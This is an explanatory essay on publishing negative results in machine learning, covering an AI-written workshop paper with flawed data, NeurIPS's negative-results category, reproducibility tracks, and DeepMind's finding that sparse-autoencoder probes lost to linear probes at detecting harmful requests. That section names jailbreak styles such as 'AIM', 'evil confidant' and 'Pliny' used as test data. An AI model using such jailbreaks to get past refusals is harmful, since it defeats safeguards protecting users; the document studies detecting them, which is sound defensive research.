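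This is a good reason to publish negative results, but not a reason to give them their own venue. The workshops' submission rules suggest a possible one. The NLP workshop accepts short abstracts of papers published elsewhere, including at main conferences. ICBINB lets authors present preliminary findings without publishing them in its proceedings, so that they can submit the full paper to another venue. A workshop with rules like these can be a step towards the main conference, though the option to submit elsewhere would be less useful if authors thought a workshop paper was enough.

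### A negative result written by a machine

One of the 43 papers that ICBINB reviewers read in 2025 was written entirely by an AI system, and it reported that a new training technique had failed. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system, The AI Scientist-v2, with university collaborators. It uses language models to propose an idea, write and run the code, analyse the results and draft the paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works and what they found when they checked the paper themselves.

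The paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to evaluate short sums should also be able to evaluate sums it has not seen. The system proposed adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's representation changed a lot from one symbol to the next, because smoother representations might combine more easily. It tested the penalty on made-up arithmetic expressions, using a long short-term memory network. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse.

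Three reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. They knew that some submissions might be machine-generated, but not which ones. The average put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, while two other papers from the same system fell short. Sakana AI had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded, so the organisers never made a final decision. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

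The phrase "fully AI-generated" might understate how much choosing people did. The researchers picked three of the system's roughly forty ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. The manuscripts they didn't submit form a small file drawer. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

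They also gave the system the workshop's theme, which called for negative results. Sakana AI expected critics to say that it had chosen a workshop for failed science, and replied that researchers, human or AI, need to discuss negative results openly.

More seriously, the team's own check found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. If this means that 57% of the test expressions had also appeared in training, only 43% of the test measured how the network handled new expressions. A penalty that raised accuracy on new expressions by ten points would then have raised the overall score by only about four, which is easier to mistake for no effect. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the technique, though the technique may well be useless.

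The published reviews do not mention the overlap. One reviewer praised the baseline and said that the experiments revealed why the penalty didn't work. The same reviewer said the penalty acted on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, but the code applied it to the representations of the input symbols. Yamada and colleagues had noted that the paper could mislead readers on this point. Another reviewer recommended acceptance but reported low confidence in the review.

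Automated drafting could still shrink the file drawer, since the TESS researchers never wrote up most of their null results. A researcher who wouldn't spend a month on a paper with a small chance of publication might spend an afternoon correcting a draft generated from the experiment's code and logs. Newer models should also write better drafts. Lu and colleagues found that the system's papers were better when it used more recently released models, although they measured this with their own automated reviewer.

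People found the overlap by examining the code, which takes time and skill, and reviewers of a four-page workshop paper rarely do it. Automated reviewing does not yet solve this. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer was about as accurate overall as human reviewers had been in an earlier NeurIPS experiment, but it would have accepted about 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers in their experiment.

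If papers become much easier to write but not to check, workshops could receive many more reports of failure without being able to tell which ones to believe. Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review and add noise to the literature. Sakana AI limited its experiment to three submissions after discussing with the organisers how to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

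## The negative-results category at NeurIPS 2026 and its alternatives

Authors can now submit a negative result to the main track of NeurIPS as well as to a workshop. In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that everyone submitting to that track would have to choose one of five contribution types:

- General, which the organisers expect most authors to choose.
- Theory, for papers that mainly offer proofs and theoretical analysis.
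- Use-Inspired, for work designed around a specific real-world need.
- Concept & Feasibility, for a very new idea that is too large to validate in one paper.
- Negative Results, for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result.

Reviewers fill in the same form for all five paper types but interpret its criteria differently for each. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission, so an author who submits a negative result under the wrong type can't ask reviewers to judge it as another type.

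### What a failed method has to show

Clarity means the same for a negative result as for any other paper. For quality, significance and originality, NeurIPS gives reviewers special instructions.

To meet the quality criterion, a paper must analyse the failure in depth, with proofs, careful experiments guided by a conjecture, or both. Reporting that an experiment did not turn out as hoped is not enough. To meet the significance criterion, the result must change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they should approach it differently. The failure of something that few people wanted does not count. The paper does not have to offer a remedy.

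To count as original, a negative result has to contradict a popular belief. The guidelines' example of a result that fails this test is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line or flat surface, cannot follow a curved boundary. The proof would be rigorous, clear and important but would surprise nobody.

The organisers also name two older papers that would have suited the category. One is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). It concerns risk scores, such as estimates of how likely a person is to commit another crime. People had proposed several tests of whether such a score treats two groups fairly. One test, calibration, requires that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and similarly for other scores. Another, balance, requires that people who reoffend have the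 same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can almost never pass both tests. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *y* the average score of those who do and *x* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*:

*p y* + (1 − *p*) *x* = *p*

If half of one group reoffends, then *x* = 1 − *y*. If a fifth of the other group does, then 4*x* = 1 − *y*. Balance requires the same *x* and *y* in both groups, so both equations must hold, which happens only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning the score predicts perfectly. Better engineering short of that won't help unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

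The other example is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang and colleagues (2016). Researchers usually explained a model's success on new data by saying that it was too simple to memorise its training data, or that its developers had penalised complexity during training. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels anyway, which showed that they were not too simple to memorise real data. They speculated that the training algorithm itself favours solutions that generalise, but they mainly argued that the old explanation fails.

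Both papers overturned other people's beliefs rather than reporting that their authors' own methods had failed. They also did well without a special category, and Zhang and colleagues' paper won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017.

### A tie on five benchmarks

Suppose a researcher invents an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. It estimates the curvature of the loss more accurately than AdamW, a standard optimiser, so it should take better steps. But it scores about the same as AdamW on five benchmarks.

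The quality rule excludes bare observations such as a table of five ties, and the table may not even establish that the optimisers are tied. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, five runs of each optimiser give the difference on each benchmark only to within about 0.7 points, so the new optimiser could be half a point better. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.2 points would take about fifty runs of each.

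The researcher can address this by measuring the accuracy of the curvature estimates during training. If they are more accurate and training is still no faster, a bug is a less likely explanation.

Significance is harder to show, because nobody uses the optimiser and its failure changes nobody's plans. Originality is probably impossible to show, because there was no popular belief that an unknown optimiser would win, and a specialist who has seen many proposed optimisers would expect a tie.

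The researcher could still make the paper about something that readers already believe. If many of them think that better curvature estimates speed up training, improving the estimates in several ways without speeding up training is evidence against that belief. But this is a much larger project, and the optimiser is only one of its tools.

Suppose the researcher instead tests a famous optimiser. Its developers reported that it trains networks twice as fast as AdamW, but the two tie once AdamW has a well-chosen learning rate. The scores could be identical to those in the first paper, but now they contradict what many readers believe, some of those readers use the optimiser, and the learning rate explains the original advantage. This paper could meet all three criteria.

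*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an improvement on a widely used one. According to the paper, Jordan found that Liu and colleagues had tuned the older optimiser badly, but said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and never documented the finding outside Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that there are probably two sides to anecdotes like this one. The negative-results category at NeurIPS 2026 would at least give Jordan somewhere to submit a paper about the finding.

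The 2022 workshop paper by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton would have a good chance under these rules, because it tested a popular explanation of generalisation in several ways. The paper by Saul and colleagues on a neural version of Lempel-Ziv compression probably wouldn't, because few people expected the method to work. The category therefore mostly helps negative results about existing methods, which were already more likely to be published.

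NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance counts for each paper type. Its October 2026 newsletter and other blog posts from that autumn don't include them. Counts for the negative-results type could miss some negative results, because authors can submit some as General papers, and the organisers recommend the Evaluations & Datasets track for those mainly about testing.

### Karl and colleagues' case for admitting more

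In 2024 Karl and colleagues suggested that conferences add a section on negative results to their reviewing guidelines, and NeurIPS has now done so. Their own criteria would admit more new methods than NeurIPS's. They agree that obvious failures aren't worth publishing, and they want authors to analyse why a method failed. But authors who can't explain the failure could offer an intuition and open questions, or at least say whether an explanation is worth looking for. Reviewers could also consider how novel the algorithm is instead of how surprising the result is. The paper on the unknown optimiser might be accepted under these criteria.

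Karl and colleagues argue mainly that unreported failures lead to duplicated work, because the next group repeats the same experiments. When two groups succeed with similar ideas at the same time, the worst outcome is two similar papers, as happened with GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. Karl and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI papers per month was doubling about every 23 months and had passed 4,000 in 2023. With so many people working on the same problems, such duplication should be common, though they don't measure how common.

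Karl and colleagues also think that rewarding the best score distorts what people work on. A careful comparison of existing methods would be useful, but a researcher has a better chance of publishing a new method. Groups without much computing power can't compete for the best score on some problems, and people who must publish regularly avoid ideas that are likely to fail. High scores may not help anyone outside the field. They cite a 2021 review of machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, which found 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising and judged none of the models clinically useful.

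An economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021), which Karl and colleagues discuss, suggests that researchers would want to publish their failures if they could, unless competition is winner-takes-all. It may be so in the busiest areas of machine learning, where several groups race for the same record.

Besides the objection about bugs and bad tuning, Karl and colleagues answer three others:

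- Papers without an improvement might lower the quality of the literature. They concede that the average paper with an improvement is likely to have more impact, and they don't want most papers to be negative.
- Reviewers might replace high scores with some other shortcut, such as fashionable topics. They reply that reviewers already favour fashionable topics.
- Conferences might publish only certain kinds of negative result. They reply that conferences already select among positive results in the same way.

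Requiring negative results to be surprising affects which failures readers see. Suppose that a popular method really works, and that 100 groups test it with experiments that detect the benefit 80% of the time. About 20 groups will find no benefit, and their results will count as surprising because they contradict a popular belief. Requiring deeper analysis should remove many of these false negatives, but the published failures would still be a biased sample.

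Almost all of their answers also rely on reviewers to sort good papers from bad, but none of the objections is about whether reviewers have the time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. If each submission had come with a paper on one abandoned project, the conference would have needed about 65,000 more reviews, at three per paper.

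Reviewers are already struggling. According to the blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, ICML received over 33,000 submissions in 2026, and its organisers rejected about 500 papers because an author had used a language model for reviewing when the rules forbade it.

Researchers can also produce failures without obvious limit, since changing one setting of the failed optimiser can give another failure the same day. A conference therefore needs some way to choose which failures to publish, and surprise is only one possible criterion.

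### Where else the two optimiser papers could go

The unknown optimiser and the famous one are useful for comparing the other routes.

| Route | What reviewers judge | Unknown optimiser ties AdamW | Famous optimiser ties a well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Negative Results type | Depth of analysis, importance, surprise | Would probably fail | Could pass |
| Pre-registration | The question and plan, before any results | Could pass | Could pass |
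| TMLR | Evidence for the claims, interest to some readers | Could pass | Could pass |
| Reproducibility track | A test of published claims | Not eligible | Eligible if the claim dates from 2025 or later |
| Refutations and Critiques track (proposed) | Rigour, and influence of the criticised work | Not eligible | The intended kind of paper |

Pre-registration with review in advance, as in a registered report, is the most direct remedy for the file drawer. The NeurIPS pre-registration workshops applied this to machine learning by reviewing proposals before the experiments. Pre-registration suits a large planned comparison better than exploratory work, where a researcher might try forty variants in a month and decide each day what to change.

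Karl and colleagues suggest a faster version. Authors would first submit a paper with the results removed, and reviewers would make an initial decision based on the idea and the experimental design. The authors would then add the results for a second check.

Hiding the results from reviewers at first gives weaker protection than a registered report, because reviewers could still reject the paper after seeing the results, and the authors would usually know the results before submitting. It would help with failures that nobody writes up, like most of those in the TESS archive, only if it persuaded more authors that writing them up is worthwhile.

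Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal that reviews papers year-round. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper doesn't have to outperform existing methods. The inventor of the unknown optimiser could claim only that it matches AdamW on five benchmarks and would have a reasonable case with enough seeds to support that claim. TMLR papers can still reach a conference audience, since NeurIPS will present 64 of them in its 2026 journal track.

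But a reviewer may still be uninterested under the standard that "some readers would be interested." Schaeffer and colleagues report that one researcher chose TMLR for a reproducibility study because the journal explicitly invites such studies, but still had to argue forcefully against reviewers' indifference.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR 2018, asks researchers to test other people's published claims. It began largely as an exercise for early-career researchers, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the challenge is an official NeurIPS track for the first time this year. The organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. TMLR must first accept each paper, and the challenge's committee then checks only that it suits the track.

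NeurIPS lists 16 accepted papers in its reproducibility track, far fewer than in the main track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published since 2025 and keeps the papers out of the conference proceedings. The date limit keeps the track current, but it excludes re-tests like Musgrave and colleagues' study of metric learning, which covered methods from 2006 to 2019. A weak baseline can take years to spread through a literature, and by then the original paper would be too old to qualify.

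Schaeffer and colleagues want a broader track for "Refutations and Critiques", because repeating an experiment does not catch every mistake. For example, several papers had reported that language and image models deteriorate quickly when developers train them on the output of earlier models, but their experiments trained each new model only on the output of the previous one. Repeating those experiments would probably have produced the same result. When later researchers used a more realistic mixture of real and generated data, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

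Conferences already accept some critiques. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) won an award for re-examining more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and finding that many claimed improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that less famous critiques are harder to get accepted because reviewers either don't care about the criticised paper or have ties to it.

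In the proposed track, the original authors would take part in reviewing a critique of their paper, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. The link matters because critiques can get little attention. One in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

The proposal has risks. Critics might attack minor errors or settle scores, so Schaeffer and colleagues would have reviewers reject nitpicking and judge how influential the criticised work is. A refutation can also be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer has experience with the problem and a stake in the proposal, having written several critiques of published work.

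None of this would help the inventor of the unknown optimiser, who has no published claim to refute. Of the routes in the table, only pre-registration and TMLR offer the inventor's paper a real chance. Pre-registration has not caught on in machine learning, so in practice the choice is TMLR or a workshop.

### Proposals for alignment research

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposes a registry of protocols for AI safety experiments, ideally linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also suggests that automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small studies, including failures that no person would have time to read. This seems less speculative now that researchers such as Briggs and colleagues use language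 models to read papers in bulk.

Scher nevertheless concludes that the registry doesn't seem like a very good idea, mainly because of doubts about competence. Readers learn almost nothing from a stranger's report that a technique failed if they don't trust the stranger to have implemented it properly. Somebody would have to check the work, and the people best able to do so may have better uses for their time. Writing up failures would also take researchers' time, for a venue that their colleagues might not respect.

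Some of the research is also private, and some might be dangerous to publish. If the registry omitted dangerous work, the gaps could show a newcomer where to look. Scher doubts this last argument because it would count against any clear map of the field.

The registry might lead researchers to all follow up the same work, or it might keep them from all trying the same bad idea first. Scher prefers two cheaper measures: respected researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The grants seem better, since they pay for the writing, the step at which the TESS researchers gave up.

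A new Alignment Journal could become the kind of venue Scher had in mind, but its organisers want to start with foundational and theoretical work, including papers that conferences might reject for not improving a benchmark score. They plan to pay reviewers, name them publicly and publish a reviewer's guide with each paper.

Early in 2026 the organisers said they did not yet plan to support replications, because they wanted to keep the initial scope narrow. One organiser thought replications were less important in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but saw a strong argument for them and left the decision to a future editorial board.

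A reader asked about accepting papers based on their experimental design instead of their results. An organiser said that, in their personal view, this was a low priority. They thought foundational work seemed less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology, and that registering it in advance would be like pre-registering a paper in numerical mathematics.

This is reasonable for a proof, which reviewers can check whatever its authors hoped to find. It is less convincing for the experiments that the journal will also accept when they bear on theory. A theorist who spends six months on a proof that doesn't work out can also leave it unpublished, and pre-registration would do little to prevent that. The organiser asked to hear from anyone who thought the alignment literature had a serious problem with publication bias.

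## Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, reported a negative result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method it had invested in heavily. Many researchers hoped SAEs would reveal the concepts a language model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to detect harmful requests and found that a simple linear classifier worked better. The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere. It had trained and released many of the SAEs that other groups used, so it had little to gain from the finding.

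### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than activations per token, so it represents each concept as a particular combination of many activations, called a direction, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once.

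An SAE is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* in which almost every entry is zero. The entries are the latents. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*z* = σ(*E x* + *a*)

*x̂* = *D z* + *b*

The SAE learns the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *a* and *b* during training. The function σ sets low values to zero. Each latent has its own column in *D*, which is a direction in activation space. If only two latents are active, one at 3 and the other at 2, *x̂* is three times the first latent's direction plus twice the second's, plus *b*.

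Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ *S*(*z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where *S*(*z*) is the sum of the latents' values in early SAEs and the number of active latents in the type DeepMind used. If the penalty counts latents, activating another one lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Without a penalty, the SAE could rebuild *x* from thousands of latents, which might be no easier to interpret than the original numbers. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, an average of 114 of the roughly 131,000 latents are active on each token.

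The formula used to train an SAE doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hoped that training it to rebuild activations from a few pieces would lead it to find the same pieces the model uses. To interpret a latent, they look at the text that activates it most, or ask another language model to do this and write a label. Many labels look sensible, but nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check them against. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that most earlier work had judged SAEs by substitutes such as reconstruction error.

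### The simple alternative

A linear probe looks for one property that the researchers already have in mind. They collect examples with and without the property, record the activations, and choose weights *w* and a constant *c* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *c*))

is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest. This takes very little computing power, but it requires labelled examples, which an SAE doesn't need.

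An SAE latent is also a weighted sum of the activations, except that σ sets low values to zero. The main difference is that a probe's weights are trained to fit the labels, while a latent's are trained to help reconstruct the activations. An SAE can therefore find a concept nobody thought to look for, but it may miss the one a researcher wants.

Both methods give each example a score, and researchers often compare the methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

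### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose the detection of harmful user requests and included an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which used data that differed in kind from the training data.

The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts. But because it can use every activation, it might pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents, each standing for a concept such as violence or danger, would have less opportunity to do this, so the team thought it might do better on unfamiliar prompts.

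Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Smith and colleagues also put harmful text inside innocent requests, such as requests to count its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming vocabulary. They kept some jailbreaks and innocent requests for the OOD test.

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
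|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", role play, "cocky genius", and a string of characters found by an automated attack | "Evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Innocent requests | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; suggest synonyms |

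A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

The team ran the prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at layer 20, where the probes were most reliable. Each prompt has many tokens, so they tried both taking the highest value across all tokens and using only the token that marks the end of the user's message. The two methods worked about equally well.

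The first results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether the comparison was fair, because its SAEs, from the Gemma Scope collection, had been trained on general text rather than the model's own conversations. The team fine-tuned these SAEs on chat data. It also trained new ones on chat data alone, which worked about as well as the fine-tuned ones.

Smith and colleagues then compared four kinds of probe:

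- a linear probe on the activations
- a probe that used the single best latent
- a probe that combined between 2 and 50 latents
- a linear probe on *x̂*, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations

The linear probe on the activations scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD test. Single latents did much worse overall and could not fit even the training data, although the best one from the fine-tuned SAEs sometimes came close to the linear probe. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. These multi-latent probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the OOD test, the opposite of what the team had predicted for a good SAE. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues report the SAE probes' scores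 only in charts.

The probe on the reconstruction helps explain the result. It could use every latent, so it cannot have lost because it was limited to a few of them.

| SAE | AUROC lost, training | AUROC lost, familiar test | AUROC lost, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 leaves an AUROC of about 0.95, so roughly one positive-negative pair in 20 is in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered on new ones.

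The linear probe performed so well that an SAE probe could at best have matched it. The experiment is good evidence that SAEs are the wrong tool for this task, but weak evidence about how they would perform on tasks where linear probes fail.

### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. There were other accidental differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed all these differences before running the final comparison.

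This correction probably favoured the linear probe. If the team had trained it on the original data, it would presumably have learned to detect question marks and done worse on the OOD test. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes unless they had read through the prompts. But they think they could have found it with simpler methods given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems without SAEs. A fairer test of SAEs as a debugging tool would give the uncorrected data to two groups, only one of which had SAEs, and compare the final classifiers.

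### A parallel study of 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe should perform poorly. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

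They tried ten settings for each of five baselines: logistic regression (the linear probe described above), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour method, a collection of decision trees and a small neural network.

The "quiver of arrows" method measures what SAEs add. It simulates a researcher who tries every baseline, picks the one that does best on validation data, and runs it on the test set. The method then repeats this with SAE probes among the options, and any increase in the test score is the benefit of having SAEs. With enough SAEs to choose from, one will probably beat the baselines on the test set by luck. Picking the winner by test score would therefore make SAEs look better than they are, which is why the choice is made on validation data. Musgrave and colleagues had found a similar mistake in metric learning papers.

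With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the methods available for selection slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs in such easy conditions, and they then tried four harder ones.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain from adding SAEs |
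| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test examples altered, for instance by translation | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it could not be used to pick a method. Those conditions used a simpler comparison between one SAE probe and logistic regression.

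One of the covariate-shift tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English, but the latent had not captured the general concept. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant improved some of the probes, but by much less than the move to unfamiliar data had worsened them.

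### Wins that disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues did find several apparent successes for SAEs, but most of them shrank or vanished when they improved the baseline.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting a type of biology-related misuse, but in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. Part of the difference might be that Kantamneni's team looked only at the last token, while Bricken's team took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni's team also used the highest values, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%.

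But this compared an SAE probe that used the whole prompt with a baseline that used one token. Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each activation, which works poorly because a single activation usually means little. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns one set of weights for how much each token matters and another for classification. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline. That is still above 2.2%, so SAEs may have a small advantage here, but more than half of their apparent wins depended on the weaker baseline.

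Sparse autoencoders also appeared to succeed at finding errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the official label really were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found labelling errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

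In a collection of human and AI-written text, a latent that mostly responded to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also discovered this using logistic regression, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what it responded to.

The researchers still saw some practical advantages in SAEs for this kind of work. Labels for many latents are already available online, and an SAE can separate several features of a dataset, while a single linear classifier gives only one direction.

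Waiting for better SAEs did not look very promising either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. The team accepts that SAE probes might beat the baselines with more work, and asks researchers to put the same effort into the baselines. McGreivy and Hakim's re-tests of fluid solvers are a good reason to do so.

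### Few earlier failures, and two more

Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised by how few negative results they could find in the large literature on SAEs. They knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. In one, by Chaudhary and Geiger, SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating different facts about geography. The other was about unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

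The small number could be a sign of a file drawer. It could also be that few people had compared SAEs with baselines at all, since Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three papers in which SAEs had helped with such a task. Both explanations may be partly right. In a comment on the DeepMind report, one researcher recalled comparing linear probes and other simple methods in 2023 and regretted that the results had appeared only as one figure in a longer paper.

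In the unlearning study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for latents that were active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on other text. Setting these latents to zero had almost no effect, but forcing just one to a negative value whenever it became active could make the model fail some questions about dangerous biology with little other damage.

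To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or 20 latents at once. The model then forgot about as much as it did under an existing method that retrains some of its weights, but it also got more unrelated questions wrong. The SAE method did less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, soon reported a version that roughly matched the existing method.

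*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers involve a chosen concept. The tests used 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was low if any of the three was low. *AxBench* also measured how well each method detected the concepts.

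| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model or writing a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting the model steered it far better than any SAE did. The concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own latents, which should have helped the SAEs. But the labels were often poor, and using labelled examples to choose a latent instead removed most of the gap in detection. Even then, the SAE was only about as good as a word-counting classifier, which scored 0.914. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later disputed part of the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*.

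The table also shows a weakness in linear probes, which were worse than SAEs at steering. A direction that identifies a concept well may work poorly for steering a model toward it.

### From one failure to a change of plan

Smith and colleagues considered their own experiment disheartening but not a sufficient reason to change direction. They gave more weight to the pattern across studies, since SAEs had also disappointed in work by Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. Where SAEs had beaten a proper baseline, the task was usually narrow, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks on which they beat the baselines.

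SAEs also had known technical flaws. Weak activations of a latent often had no clear meaning, and a latent could fail to respond to some examples of the concept it seemed to represent. The team had invested heavily in SAEs in the hope that they would transform interpretability. It now thought this unlikely and stopped prioritizing basic SAE research. It also suggested that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. The team planned to study other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive.

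The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models, and did not recommend that everyone give up on them. It thought further research could be worthwhile if it focused on the limitations of SAEs rather than small improvements in reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues were frank about how hard it is to learn from a failure on a single task. SAEs might be badly suited to that task and work well on others that matter. A success can mislead in the same way if the researchers happened to pick a favourable task. By the end they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They gave four possible reasons for the result:

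- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a perfect SAE might fail too.
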